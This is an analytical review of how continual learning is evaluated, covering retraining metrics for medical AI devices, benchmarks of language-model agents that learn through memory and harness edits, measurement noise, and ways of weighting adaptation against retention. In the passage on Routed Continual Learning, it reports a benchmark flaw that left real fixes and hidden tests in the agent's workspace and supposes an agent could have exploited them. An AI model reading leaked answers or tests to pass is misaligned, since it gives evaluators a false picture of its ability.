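| Scenario | Old version, old test | Old version, new test | New version, new test | Learning | Potential | Reported change |
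|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: easier data | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | −0.20 | +0.20 |
| B: better model | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 | +0.20 | 0 | +0.20 |
| Harmful update | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.80 | −0.05 | −0.25 | +0.20 |

In the third case, the update made the device worse for current patients, but the reported score rose as much as in the other two. Burgon and colleagues advise developers to examine the new dataset when learning is negative but performance has risen.

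The name "potential" suggests room for improvement, which exists only if some model could do well on the new data. If a new scanner produces blurrier images, retraining may not recover the performance the old version lost. Checking whether it can be recovered requires a reference model trained on all the data, like the one used to measure intransigence.

The shared term *R(V−1,V)* is also what prequential evaluation would record if each version counted as one step. It is the performance patients get until the developer releases the new version.

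### Three simulated changes of population

The third measure, retention, is a weighted average of the new version's scores on all the earlier test sets:

Retention = *W(0)*·*R(V,V−1)* + *W(1)*·*R(V,V−2)* + … + *W(V−1)*·*R(V,0)*

The weight *W(t)* is proportional to e^(−0.5*t), so each step back in time reduces it by about 39%. For version 4, the four earlier test sets have weights of about 46%, 28%, 17% and 10%. The article's printed rule for scaling the weights leaves out the oldest test set, although the retention formula includes it. Under that rule, the weights for version 4 would add up to 1.11 instead of 1, so the omission is probably a slip.

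Burgon and colleagues use the decay because old data gradually lose relevance, and they let the developer choose its rate. They consider low retention a concern only when the device is still intended for earlier patient populations.

The researchers tried the measures on X-ray images with ResNet-18, a small image network already trained on ordinary photographs. They defined each population by its image archive and type of X-ray machine. The mixture of populations changed over five steps, which consisted of an original version and four updates. At each step they trained the network on 1,050 patients and tested it on 300, half of them with the disease. They repeated each experiment 25 times. They scored the model by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

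In the first simulation, one population gradually gave way to another. Potential was highest at the first update, when the new population appeared, and learning followed it closely. Performance and retention stayed fairly stable.

The second simulation used the same data, but the researchers froze all but the last layer of the network after the original version. The AUROC fell gradually, learning stayed below potential at every update, and retention held steady. Burgon and colleagues correctly attribute the decline to limited plasticity, since they imposed the limit themselves and the flexible network had kept up on the same data. The measures alone would not have identified this cause. The AUROC falls exactly when learning is smaller than potential, so that pattern is only another description of the decline. It would look the same for a flexible network whose new images were harder to read.

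The third simulation moved through three populations. Learning and potential rose at updates 1 and 3, when a new population first appeared, and fell at updates 2 and 4. The AUROC was highest at update 2, where potential was lowest, so Burgon and colleagues credit that peak more to easier data than to a better model. At update 3 the AUROC dipped while retention rose. They suggest that the harder training data also improved the model on patients from earlier updates. Another possible explanation is that the apparently easy test set from update 2 entered the retention score at update 3, with about half of the total weight. Retention measures the level of performance, not the change since learning, so it can rise without any change in what the model remembers.

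A manufacturer has one device rather than 25 repetitions, so sampling error matters more in practice. With 300 test patients, an AUROC near 0.80 has a margin of error of about 0.05. The potential measure compares scores on two test sets, so its margin is about 0.07 if they share no patients. The learning measure is more precise because it tests both versions on the same patients.

### Agents that learn without changing their weights

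A language-model agent uses a language model to do a job over many steps, for example by running commands or querying a database. Retraining the model after every job would take too much computation. Many agents therefore learn by changing the harness, the text and code around the model, including its instructions, memory of past jobs and saved procedures. Such an agent can forget by overwriting a note or by failing to retrieve one it still has.

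*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents improve with experience in six domains. In each domain, an agent works through a sequence of problems that share a hidden structure, which it can discover along the way but cannot learn from general training.

| Domain | Problems | What an agent can learn | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio monitoring | 90 scans | All the transmitters on a band | More transmitters become active |
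| Bug fixing | 19 issues | Layout and test commands of a software project | A second project replaces the first |
| Survival estimates | 20 datasets | Which factors predict survival of a fictional disease | Each of five studies records different variables |
| Database questions | 40 questions | Obscure table names and formats | A migration alters some tables after question 20 |
| Poker | 120 hands | Fixed habits of three opponents | The opponent changes four times |
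| Sales forecasts | 12 years | Growth rates shared by stores and products | The store whose data are visible |

Most of these changes do not alter the facts that the agent has to learn. Asawa and colleagues describe the radio change as "epistemic rather than real", because the set of transmitters stays the same and only becomes easier to observe. The survival factors and growth rates are also constant. The database and poker domains do contain real drift. After the database migration, a query that used to return current prices may return old ones. In poker, the same cards call for a different bet against a different opponent.

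The basic score is prequential, with a reward for each problem. In the database domain, the agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. If its answer is correct, its reward is the fraction of the 15 queries it did not use. Otherwise, the reward is 0.

A strong model could score well without learning anything, so Asawa and colleagues run the same system a second time without any memory of earlier problems. The gain on a problem is the reward with memory minus the reward without it. To compare domains, they divide by the room for improvement:

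Normalised gain = (mean with memory − mean without) / (maximum − mean without)

In the database domain, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, earned a mean reward of 0.375 out of a maximum of 1 when its whole history of earlier questions was left in its input, and 0.163 without memory. Its normalised gain is therefore (0.375 − 0.163)/(1 − 0.163), or about 25%. Normalised reward uses the same formula but replaces each system's own score without memory with that of GPT-5.4, which is 0.138 here. This gives about 27%.

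Across all six domains, this simple system was the best of the twelve tested, with a normalised reward of 22.3% and a normalised gain of 25.4%. Systems with dedicated memory tools did no better. ACE, for example, which maintains an edited playbook of lessons, had a gain of 8.6% and was the most expensive to run. The ranking at the top is uncertain because the margins of error are several points wide.

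Systems can rank very differently on gain and reward. In the survival domain, Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the lowest reward of the twelve systems but the highest gain, because its score without memory was even lower. Gain measures how much experience helped, so an operator choosing a system also needs to know its reward.

The published margins also understate the uncertainty of the gain. Asawa and colleagues ran most systems five times with memory but only once without it, and within each domain they give the gain the same margin as the reward, which leaves out chance variation in the run without memory. *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026) uses the mean of five runs without memory as a shared reference for all methods that use the same model. This reduces the noise, but methods that use the same model then rank in the same order by gain as by score.

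### Whether the benchmark tests old knowledge

Asawa and colleagues split the gain into stability and plasticity. Stability is the gain on the first problem of each new stage, such as the first hand against a new opponent, and plasticity is the gain on the remaining problems. Stability here measures whether earlier experience helps with something new, which is closer to forward transfer than to what stability means for neural networks. An agent could forget every detail of the first software project and still have high stability if general debugging habits helped it with the second.

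Poker is the exception, because the first opponent returns at hand 51 and the second at hand 96. Asawa and colleagues designed these stages to test recall of recurring concepts. A drop in score at these stages is as ambiguous as any other dip in a prequential score when an old concept returns. The first hand after a return is the least informative, because the agent has seen almost no sign of the change. The results tables give totals for all 120 hands, so they do not show performance after each return separately.

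The benchmark has no held-out test of earlier stages, so its gain measures how much experience helps on the problems that arrive next. An evaluator could add a retention test to the database domain with little extra work. The migration changes only some tables, so the last 20 questions could be split into those that depend on altered tables and those that do not. A drop in gain on the second group would indicate forgetting.

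### One memory for unrelated problems

Asawa and colleagues ran each domain separately, whereas a deployed agent may get all kinds of work in one stream. Philip, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Routed Continual Learning*, mixed the 301 problems at random with 97 customer-service conversations from a banking benchmark, keeping the order within each domain. They compared one history shared by all problems with two alternatives in which a language model assigns each problem to a group with its own memory. In the second alternative, the language model also chooses the type of memory. The table gives the normalised gain over the same model without memory.

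| Model | One shared history | Separate histories | Separate memories of different types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.019 | 0.229 | 0.265 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.043 | 0.307 | 0.381 |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.028 | 0.159 | 0.207 |
| Opus 5 | −0.029 | 0.193 | 0.265 |

Keeping one full history worked best when each domain ran alone, but it barely helped in the mixed stream. For Opus 5, it was slightly worse than having no memory.

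This could be because irrelevant history distracts the model or because it pushes out useful history. Philip and colleagues limited each history to 100,000 tokens (word pieces) and dropped the oldest first. Separate histories each had their own limit, so the agent could store more in total than with one shared history, although it read no more than 100,000 tokens of history at a time. The result is still strong in practice, since separate histories also cost 65–72% less to run.

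The same work found a flaw in the code released with the benchmark. In the bug-fixing domain, the agent's workspace contained later versions of the project, including the real fixes and the tests that were supposed to be hidden. It is unknown whether any agent exploited this. The flaw was present whether or not agents had memory, so it may have distorted reward more than gain, but an agent with memory could have found the fixes once and remembered where to look. Philip and colleagues closed the leak. They also stopped agents from saving files between sales forecasts, because those files act as a second memory in addition to the one being tested. With these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol reached a normalised reward of 0.464 and Opus 5 reached 0.401, but neither figure is strictly comparable with the earlier 22.3%.

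### Frozen checkpoints tested on every family

In *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) apply continual-learning evaluation to agents. They divide a stream into blocks of 50 training problems, each from one family, without telling the agent where a block ends. After each block they freeze a copy of the harness and test it on held-out problems from all families in the stream, including those still to come. The results form the accuracy matrix, with an extra row at the top for the agent before any learning.

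Let *A(t,k)* be the accuracy on family *k* of the harness frozen at position *t*, and let *B(k)* be the accuracy of the unedited agent. Three quantities describe each family:

- **Plasticity** is *A* at the end of the family's own block, minus *B(k)*.
- **Interference** is the average drop below *B(k)* at the checkpoints before the family's block, with any rise counted as zero.
- **Forgetting** is the drop from the end of the family's block to the end of the stream, again with any rise counted as zero.

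Stability is the negative of the sum of interference and forgetting. Chen and colleagues average every quantity over families. Backward transfer (BWT) does not include interference because it covers only tasks the learner has already seen.

The most revealing stream has what Chen and colleagues call workflow drift. In both of its families, the agent fulfils requests with the same software tools. In the first, requests lack necessary details, so the agent should ask the user for them. In the second, requests are complete, and unnecessary questions count against the agent. The researchers tested three learning methods, all with Gemini 3.6 Flash. GEPA rewrites a section of the shared instructions. ReasoningBank stores lessons and retrieves the one from the most similar past problem. Meta-Harness edits instructions, memory files and code, and keeps an edit only if it improves accuracy on a validation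 set. The figures are percentage points above the unedited agent, except for stability.

| Method | Incomplete requests, after their block | Incomplete requests, at the end | Complete requests, at the end | Plasticity | Stability | Final average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | +15.5 | +2.5 | +6.5 | +11.0 | −6.5 | +4.5 |
| ReasoningBank | +12.5 | +4.5 | +4.5 | +8.5 | −4.8 | +4.5 |
| Meta-Harness | +9.5 | +11.5 | −2.0 | +3.8 | −0.5 | +4.8 |

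The three final averages are almost identical, although GEPA learned the first family and then lost most of it, while Meta-Harness kept the first family and never learned the second. An evaluator who tested only the final harness would have found almost no difference in average score.

The loss is forgetting rather than justified adaptation. Unlike the five digit questions, the two families do not contradict each other, because an agent can follow one rule for both, asking when a detail is missing and otherwise proceeding. GEPA's agent asked for clarification on 29.8% of the incomplete requests after the first block but on only 11.2% after the second, although the right response had not changed.

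Meta-Harness appears stable mainly because its validation check rejected at least half of the proposed edits. When Chen and colleagues removed the check, Meta-Harness's stability fell from −0.5 to −5.5.

Interference was largest in a longer stream that began with two blocks of database problems. By the end of these blocks, GEPA's accuracy on incomplete requests had fallen 6.8 points below the unedited agent's, before the agent had trained on any such requests. The rewritten instructions told the agent to explore databases, so it ran lookups when it should have asked the user. Because the agent's learning is written down, the evaluator can read what a block added and compare checkpoints to see what a later block deleted. At one point GEPA condensed seven sections on database queries from 3,386 characters to 1,034, and by the end of the stream its gain on one of the two database families had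 disappeared.

Chen and colleagues conclude that current methods trade stability for plasticity. Their averages over four streams only partly support this. GEPA had the highest plasticity (6.2) and the worst stability (−4.3), but ReasoningBank did better than Meta-Harness on both plasticity (3.3 against 2.2) and stability (−1.9 against −2.1).

Interleaving, the standard remedy for forgetting in neural networks, harmed GEPA. When Chen and colleagues mixed the four families of the longer stream evenly, GEPA's final advantage fell from 5.8 points to 0.9, because rules for all four families had to fit in the same instructions. Philip and colleagues' shared history probably had a related problem.

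### Scores that change without an update

Language models can answer the same question differently on different attempts, so part of any difference between two checkpoints is noise. Chen and colleagues gave each agent eight attempts at every held-out problem, which reduces the noise but does not remove it. The unedited agent scored between 50.7% and 52.5% on the same database family in three streams, so a stability of −0.5 is probably indistinguishable from zero. Counting rises as zero also biases the stability score downward, because random rises can no longer offset random drops.

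Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Self-Evolving Memory Systems Lose Their Gains*, measured this noise in systems that repeatedly revise their own memory and keep a revision if the score improves. They did this by evaluating unchanged versions several times. Between two evaluations, about 3% of outcomes changed in systems that scored answers by word overlap, and about 10% in systems that used a language model as judge. Depending on the system, 50% to 96% of the accepted improvements were within the range expected from noise. The changes in outcomes came mostly from generating new answers. In one system, generating new answers changed 7.5% of outcomes, while judging the same answers again changed 0.4%.

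When Fang and colleagues re-evaluated the initial versions of this system, a third of the questions they had failed came out correct, but the overall score moved by less than 4 points. A developer who looks at individual questions to see what an update broke therefore needs repeated tests of the old version too.

They recommend counting repairs (questions that go from wrong to right) and regressions (right to wrong) separately. An update that repairs 10 of 100 questions and breaks 8 raises the score by only 2 points, although it changes the answers to 18 questions. In their experiments, repairs fell towards the level of noise over successive rounds while regressions continued, so in most settings late revisions broke at least as many questions as they fixed. Burgon and colleagues' learning measure is also a net change, so it can hide regressions in the same way. This matters for medical devices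 because eight newly missed diagnoses may matter more than ten new correct ones.

### Which claims each design supports

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) sorts evaluations by what the evaluator observes, and argues that each of four designs supports a stronger claim than the one before:

- **Snapshots** test only the final state of the memory, for example with questions about a long conversation. They can show that the agent is able to use stored information now, but not when it learned or lost anything.
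- **Streams** record the reward on a changing sequence of problems. They measure performance during learning.
- **Reprobes** repeat the same test, or an equally difficult variant, at several points in time. They can show retention.
- **Interventional panels** combine reprobes with a log of what happened between them and with matched runs with and without memory. They can connect a gain or loss to its cause.

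A simulation in *AhaBench* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows how a final result can differ from performance over time. An agent ran a vending business for a simulated year. One model finished with a profit of $495, but its cumulative profit averaged over the year was −$10 because it recovered from early losses late in the year.

Results on a stream of tasks support a claim about learning only if the evaluator can rule out that the agent could already do the work. The *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) has 120 ladders of five work assignments, and an agent must pass each level to reach the next. The best system passed 47.7% of all levels and completed 23.3% of the ladders. An agent with a constant 75% chance of passing each level it reached would pass about 46% of all levels and complete about 24% of the ladders. The best system's results are therefore compatible with no learning, or with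 learning that only offsets the increasing difficulty of the assignments.

A matched run without memory removes this ambiguity. Continual Learning Bench and *ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) are both streams with this control. *ContinualSkillBench* orders 100 tasks in each of five domains by difficulty, and experience improved the normalised reward in 14 of 15 combinations of model and domain. In a closer comparison over two models and three domains, the mean reward was 0.465 without experience, 0.569 with the plain history and 0.568 with a library of skills that the agent wrote for itself. The gain is evidence of learning, but on average the skill library did no better than the plain history. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) studies the same question in machine-learning research by measuring how the state kept from earlier projects affects an agent's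 starting point, exploration and final result.

None of these stream scores directly measures retention. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* lists Continual Learning Bench among the benchmarks that support claims about retention, but the benchmark's only direct evidence of retention comes from its two returning poker opponents.

Matched runs also differ in computation, because an agent with memory reads more text. In Philip and colleagues' mixed stream, Opus 5 cost about $162 per run without memory and $914 with one shared history. The difference would have paid for several attempts per problem without memory. The paper on agent memory therefore recommends baselines with equal computation.

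*AhaBench* also tests transfer. An agent solves six mystery stories by asking yes-or-no questions, then attempts a seventh without hints. The evaluator compares its score on the seventh with its score on a first attempt at the same story without the earlier six. Qwen 3.6 Plus gained 12.6 points out of 100 and was the only one of five models whose gain was clearly above zero, but a test with only seven stories could easily miss smaller gains.

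Chen and colleagues' checkpoints are reprobes, and the unedited agent serves as the run without memory. Their data are also enough to calculate the retention score from the paper on agent memory. The score is the gain that remains after later learning divided by the original gain, provided the original gain was positive. On the incomplete requests, GEPA kept 2.5 of the 15.5 points it had gained, or 16%. ReasoningBank kept 36% of its original gain, and Meta-Harness ended with 121%. These ratios don't distinguish loss caused by elapsed time from loss caused by the 50 conflicting problems in between. Separating the two would take a second run with unrelated problems in place of the conflicting ones. Checkpoints every 50 problems could also miss a stability gap.

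The measures for medical devices include reprobes, since retention repeats the old tests, but they compare each version only with the one before it. The equivalent of comparing with an agent without memory would be to test the original locked model on the current patients. Without that comparison, a series of updates can look better than it is. Suppose the original version scores 0.85 on winter patients. Version 1, retrained on summer patients, scores 0.70 when winter returns, and version 2 raises the score to 0.80. Version 2's learning is +0.10, although the device would have scored 0.85 if nobody had updated it.

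## Combining adaptation and retention into one score

An operator choosing between two learners may not be able to rank them by separate scores for the current concept and past concepts, because each learner can do better on one of the scores. Researchers therefore often combine the two scores into a single number. Every such number gives each concept a weight, even if its formula has no explicit weights.

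### The weights inside familiar scores

Average accuracy (ACC) after *k* tasks gives the current task a weight of 1/*k*, so past tasks together have half the weight after two tasks and 95% after twenty. Splitting the same stream into more tasks therefore gives the past more weight. A plain prequential score gives absent concepts a weight of zero, and so does the gain metric for language-model agents, which uses only the problems that arrive.

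The decaying weights that Burgon and colleagues use for medical devices lie in between. They weight only earlier test sets this way, but an evaluator could include the current one. With their decay rate and five concepts, the current concept would have 43% of the weight and the four past ones together 57%.

Suppose learner A scores 0.95 on the current concept and 0.40 on each past one, while learner B scores 0.85 and 0.80. The table shows their combined scores after five concepts.

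| Score | Weight on past concepts | Learner A | Learner B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prequential accuracy | 0% | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Forecast that 20% of queries concern the past | 20% | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Decaying weights | 57% | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| ACC | 80% | 0.51 | 0.81 |

If a fraction *q* of future queries concerns past concepts, A's expected accuracy is 0.95 − 0.55*q* and B's is 0.85 − 0.05*q*. They tie at *q* = 0.2. In general, if one learner leads by *a* on the current concept and the other by *b* on past ones, the tie is at

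*q\** = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

Here that is 0.10/(0.10 + 0.40) = 0.2. The ranking therefore depends on a forecast of how people will use the system, which the learners' test results don't provide. ACC cannot favour A, because with two or more tasks it gives the past at least half the weight.

The weight a score gives to each checkpoint can also change how methods rank. When Chen and colleagues gave language-model agents a stream of complete and incomplete requests, the three methods had almost the same final average, with Meta-Harness marginally ahead. When scores were averaged over both checkpoints, GEPA led with 6.4 points and Meta-Harness came last with 4.5.

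### Relearning when a concept returns

The break-even point of 20% assumes that A stays at 0.40 on old concepts. That is realistic if old queries arrive one at a time among current ones, but if an old concept returns for a long stretch, A has time to relearn it.

Suppose an old concept returns for 1,000 examples and A recovers within 100 of them. Even if A's accuracy stays at 0.40 until then and is 0.95 afterward, its average is (100 × 0.40 + 900 × 0.95)/1,000 = 0.895. B's average is between 0.80, if it does not improve, and 0.85, if it reaches its usual accuracy immediately. A has the higher average either way, although it had forgotten far more.

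Which model scores higher depends on the length of the visit. A makes about 55 extra errors per visit while relearning, so it beats B only on visits longer than about 370 examples if B stays at 0.80, or 550 if B reaches 0.85. If labels arrive 300 examples late, A stays at 0.40 for 400 examples and averages 0.73, which is worse than B.

A and B can therefore rank differently on two streams even when 20% of the queries in each concern the past. They tie at 0.84 if the old queries are scattered, but if those queries come in blocks of 1,000, A averages about 0.94 and B at most 0.85.

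The evaluator cannot tell from A's score of 0.40 how fast A will relearn, and so has to measure this separately. Zhou describes the benefit of earlier learning as a form of forward transfer, in which having once learned a fact changes how much training it takes to learn it again.

### Choosing the weights openly

An evaluator can also state the weights. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues rescale seven criteria to between 0 and 1 and add them up with chosen weights. The criteria are accuracy, "remembering" (1 minus any average forgetting), improvement on old tasks, forward transfer, and efficiency in model size, stored examples and computation. The researchers tested five methods on 100 classes of small photographs that arrived in ten batches. The table shows four of the methods under two sets of weights. The second set gives accuracy 40% and remembering 15%.

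| Method | Accuracy | Remembering | Score, equal weights | Score, second weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive fine-tuning | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.514 | 0.553 |
| Retraining on all data so far | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.513 | 0.622 |
| EWC | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.489 | 0.645 |
| LwF | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.577 | 0.655 |

With equal weights, fine-tuning ranked second of the five methods because it got full marks for model size and storage. It was just ahead of full retraining, whose accuracy was nearly twice as high. Under the second set of weights, fine-tuning came last. LwF came first under both sets and a third, so its lead is better supported than the rest of the ranking.

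Equal weights favor retention here because the criteria overlap. Accuracy is the mean of the 55 entries on and below the diagonal of the accuracy matrix, and 45 of them are scores on old batches. Remembering measures retention again, and no criterion measures accuracy on the current batch alone. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues treat the combined score as optional and consider it most useful when a community has agreed on the weights or an application clearly determines them.

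### Lifetime performance as the only goal

Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an evaluator should not weigh adaptation against retention at all. They propose one objective, the average reward over an endless stream, subject to a limit on computation per step:

*r̄* = lim inf (as *T* → ∞) of the expected value of [*R(1)* + *R(2)* + … + *R(T)*] / *T*

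Here *R(t)* is the reward at step *t*. The limit inferior (lim inf) is the lowest level the average keeps returning to if it never settles. With a reward of 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one, the objective is online accuracy on an endless stream.

Retention then counts only to the extent that it improves later predictions. Kumar and colleagues argue that accuracy on previous tasks, the most common measure in continual learning, may require a system to remember more than it needs. For example, a fraud detector does not need to remember a technique that new security measures have made impossible. A system can also forget something it will need again if it can relearn it quickly, as when a programmer relearns a forgotten programming language for a year-long project.

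The argument depends on the limit on computation, because a learner without one could keep retraining on its whole history and would have no reason to forget. Under a limit, forgetting can improve performance even if the underlying process never changes. Kumar and colleagues describe an electricity price forecaster whose network is too small to hold the patterns of two seasons, so it does best by relearning each season when it arrives.

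They do not specify the exact form of the limit. One way to impose it is the real-time test by Ghunaim and colleagues, in which slow learners miss part of the stream.

Kumar and colleagues used handwritten digits to test the consequences of their objective. Each task shuffled the pixels and labels of the MNIST images differently, so that learning one task would help little with another. The first task came back at every other position in the sequence, and the other tasks never returned. All learners used replay and made one update per step.

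- A learner that could store only 1,000 images forgot a task that never returned much faster than one that could store a million, but their average accuracies were similar.
- A learner that erased its network and memory after every task did worse than one that kept them when each task lasted 2,000 steps. When tasks lasted 20,000 steps, it was only slightly behind.
- With smaller networks and the longer tasks, the learner that erased everything came out ahead. The other learner's accuracy fell over time in the smallest network, which had only 10 units in each hidden layer.

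The first result is weaker than it looks because both learners store a random sample of everything they have seen, so about half of the smaller memory held images from the recurring task. That learner probably forgot only what the stream never tested again. The second result shows the same trade-off as the example of A and B, where relearning is worthwhile on long visits. Shuffling pixels and labels also removed most of the benefit that old data can bring to new tasks, so the experiment provides little evidence about streams like the landmark photographs, where old images help with new ones.

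### What a lifetime score needs from the stream

The lifetime objective still weights each concept by how often it appears in the stream, so the evaluator needs a stream that resembles the system's future use. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that in real applications people usually can't specify how the environment will produce its data, so in practice the evaluator has to use a recording or a simulation.

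A recording can be too short to reward retention. The 40 weeks of Czech network traffic contain only one Christmas, so retaining December's traffic patterns could lower a forecaster's score but not raise it.

The same problem occurs in simulations. *Online Fast Adaptation and Knowledge Accumulation* (2020) scores a pretrained learner by its cumulative accuracy on a stream that switches at random between old and new tasks. The paper points out that this score implicitly allows forgetting, because a learner can forget part of a rare task to make room for common ones. At each step, the current task continues with probability α; otherwise the stream switches to another task chosen uniformly at random. With 20 tasks and α = 0.99, each visit to a task lasts 100 steps on average. A test of 1,000 steps contains about ten visits, of which only about two return to an earlier task. A test of 20,000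 steps contains about 200 visits, of which roughly 180 are returns. Lengthening the test therefore gives retention much more weight, even though the switching process is the same.

Frequently recurring classes can also make a learner's memory look better than it is. *Multi-Scale Structural Features for Continual, Comprehensible Visual Recognition* (2026) presented the same MNIST images in different orders. When the classes recurred in cycles, methods that penalise changes to the network matched the paper's own method. When each class appeared in one block and never returned, the penalty methods fell to chance accuracy, so their earlier performance had depended on the stream repeating old classes. On streams of 500 segments with recurring classes, *Class-Incremental Learning with Repetition* (2023) found that even naive fine-tuning gradually improved on classes missing from the current segment.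 More repetition helped fine-tuning a lot, while replay stopped benefiting after a point. *Continual Learning in the Presence of Repetition* (2024) stresses that in such streams the environment determines which concepts come back. The rate of recurrence that a benchmark designer chooses therefore affects how much a method against forgetting appears to help.

A long natural stream can supply realistic weights. *EgoAdapt* (2023) studies video from cameras worn in daily life, and measures forgetting only when an action recurs. It compares the model just after it trains on one occurrence with the model just before it trains on the next. The training users' streams contained 782 recurrences of 270 actions. Common actions count for more in the average, as they would in use, but an action that occurs only once has no weight, even if the person would have repeated it a month after the recording ended.

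Finally, an average over infinite time ignores any finite period. Kumar and colleagues note that a learner that performs very badly for its first 10,000 steps gets the same score as one that performs well from the start. They suspect that a second criterion is rarely necessary, because slow learners keep losing reward after every change. But an operator who will use a system for two years needs a score that includes a bad first month.

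### Reporting adaptation and retention separately

Other researchers leave the weighting to the reader. Cossu and colleagues recommend running both protocols, but they disagree with Kumar and colleagues about the goal. They think a learner should keep knowledge accessible for possible reuse even when it is not immediately useful, although they accept that limited resources make some forgetting necessary. The disagreement is largely about how well anyone can predict which knowledge will be needed again. When this is hard to predict, keeping an old skill is a form of insurance, and a short test stream will undervalue it.

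Two scores are also useful for diagnosis, since a developer would respond differently to slow learning and to forgetting. They are enough to choose between two learners if one is better on both. In Hammoud and colleagues' comparison on the landmark photographs, OverAdapt, which exploits repeated labels, has higher online accuracy, and the network trained on random past examples has higher retention. By the formula above, the two tie when about 56% of queries concern the past. But on near-future accuracy, a better measure of adaptation, OverAdapt falls far below the other network. That network is then better on both scores, so the choice doesn't require a forecast of how often queries will concern the past. Weighting the original scores would only have hidden the flaw in online accuracy.

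When neither learner scores higher on both adaptation and retention, as with A and B, the reader needs a forecast of what share of queries will concern the past. A reader without one may average the two scores, which assumes that share is half.

Each score also has its own weights. *Replay on Demand* (2026) evaluates language models that continue pretraining on new text. It measures adaptation by the model's prediction loss on held-out text from the new collection and retention by its loss on general text. It also tests four groups of abilities and averages forgetting over the groups, so small gains in three groups can offset the loss of an ability that a user depends on. Because retention scores usually come from models that have had no chance to relearn, a reader could not tell from the two scores that A can beat B on long return visits.

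### Putting the worst case first

An average score can stay high despite a rare collapse if performance is good the rest of the time. De Lange and colleagues argue that worst-case performance matters for learners in the real world, especially in safety-critical uses. They also argue that, because accuracy on old tasks can drop sharply when the data change, an attacker who controls part of the stream could cause a drop on purpose.

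A cautious operator who cannot forecast *q* has another reason to look at the worst case. B is at most 10 points less accurate than A, which happens when no query concerns the past, while A can be up to 40 points less accurate than B.

If the operator knows that errors on past concepts do more harm, the same calculation can give them more weight. Suppose only 5% of queries concern the past. Per 100 queries, A then makes 9.5 fewer errors than B on the current concept and 2 more on old ones. B is the better choice only if an error on an old concept does more than 4.75 times as much harm as one on the current concept. The harm from a missed diagnosis in a rare group of patients may well exceed that threshold.

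Worst-case accuracy weights all tasks equally, as ACC does, so a collapse on one task can be hard to see in the average. If nine earlier tasks never fall below 0.90 and a tenth falls to 0.10, the average low point is still at least 0.82. An operator who cannot accept a failure on any task needs the lowest single value instead of the average. De Lange and colleagues tuned replay for the highest ACC before measuring its low points, so a learner tuned to avoid drops might do better.

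A strict worst-case ranking can favour a learner that is worse in nearly all conditions. A third learner that scores 0.81 on everything beats B's lowest score of 0.80, yet B has the higher expected accuracy unless more than 80% of queries concern the past. Including a concept that contradicts the current one would make the ranking even less useful, because even the best possible learner would then have a very low minimum. The evaluator therefore has to know which concepts remain in use and how low a score on each is acceptable, and can then use the worst case as a requirement rather than a ranking. If every concept in use must stay above 0.75, the evaluator rules out A and compares B with the remaining learners on expected accuracy.

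How strict the requirement should be also depends on how developers update the system. Burgon and colleagues suggest that a medical model retrained rarely, on large, diverse datasets, can favour plasticity because each new dataset represents its patients well. They warn that a frequently updated model may behave unpredictably if it adapts too closely to each new population.

### What readers need to apply their own weights

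A reader can compute any of these scores from two sets of results, but cannot compute one score from another. The first set, for past concepts, is the full accuracy matrix, with the size and date of each test set and a note of any concept whose correct labels have since changed. The second, for the current concept, is the loss on every example in the stream, in order, with the time at which each label arrived. An evaluator can publish both even when privacy rules forbid releasing the underlying data.

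To measure relearning, the evaluator can extend few-shot evaluation by reporting accuracy on each old concept after the learner has seen, say, 10, 100 and 1,000 examples of it again. From this curve, a reader can work out the average accuracy however long the concept returns for, as in the example of A and B. The evaluator should also report how much computation each learner used, since a learner may recover faster only by making more updates per example.

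Evaluators should report how many concepts in the stream came back, after how long, and for how many examples each time. If none came back, they should state that the lifetime score gives no evidence about the value of retention. Kumar and colleagues tune their learners on one sequence of tasks, reset them, and report results on other sequences with different tasks. This prevents tuning to particular tasks, but the sequences share a schedule in which the same task returns in every other position. Results on several schedules would show whether a ranking depends on this schedule.

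A report that ranks two learners can give the break-even point together with its uncertainty. Suppose A and B were tested on separate sets of 1,000 examples of the current concept. A's 10-point lead has a margin of error of about 2.6 points, and that alone puts the break-even point anywhere between 16% and 24%. An operator who expects 5% of queries to concern past concepts, scattered among the others, can choose A with some confidence, and one who expects 40% can choose B. An operator who expects 20% would gain more from a better forecast of how the old queries will arrive than from better test data.
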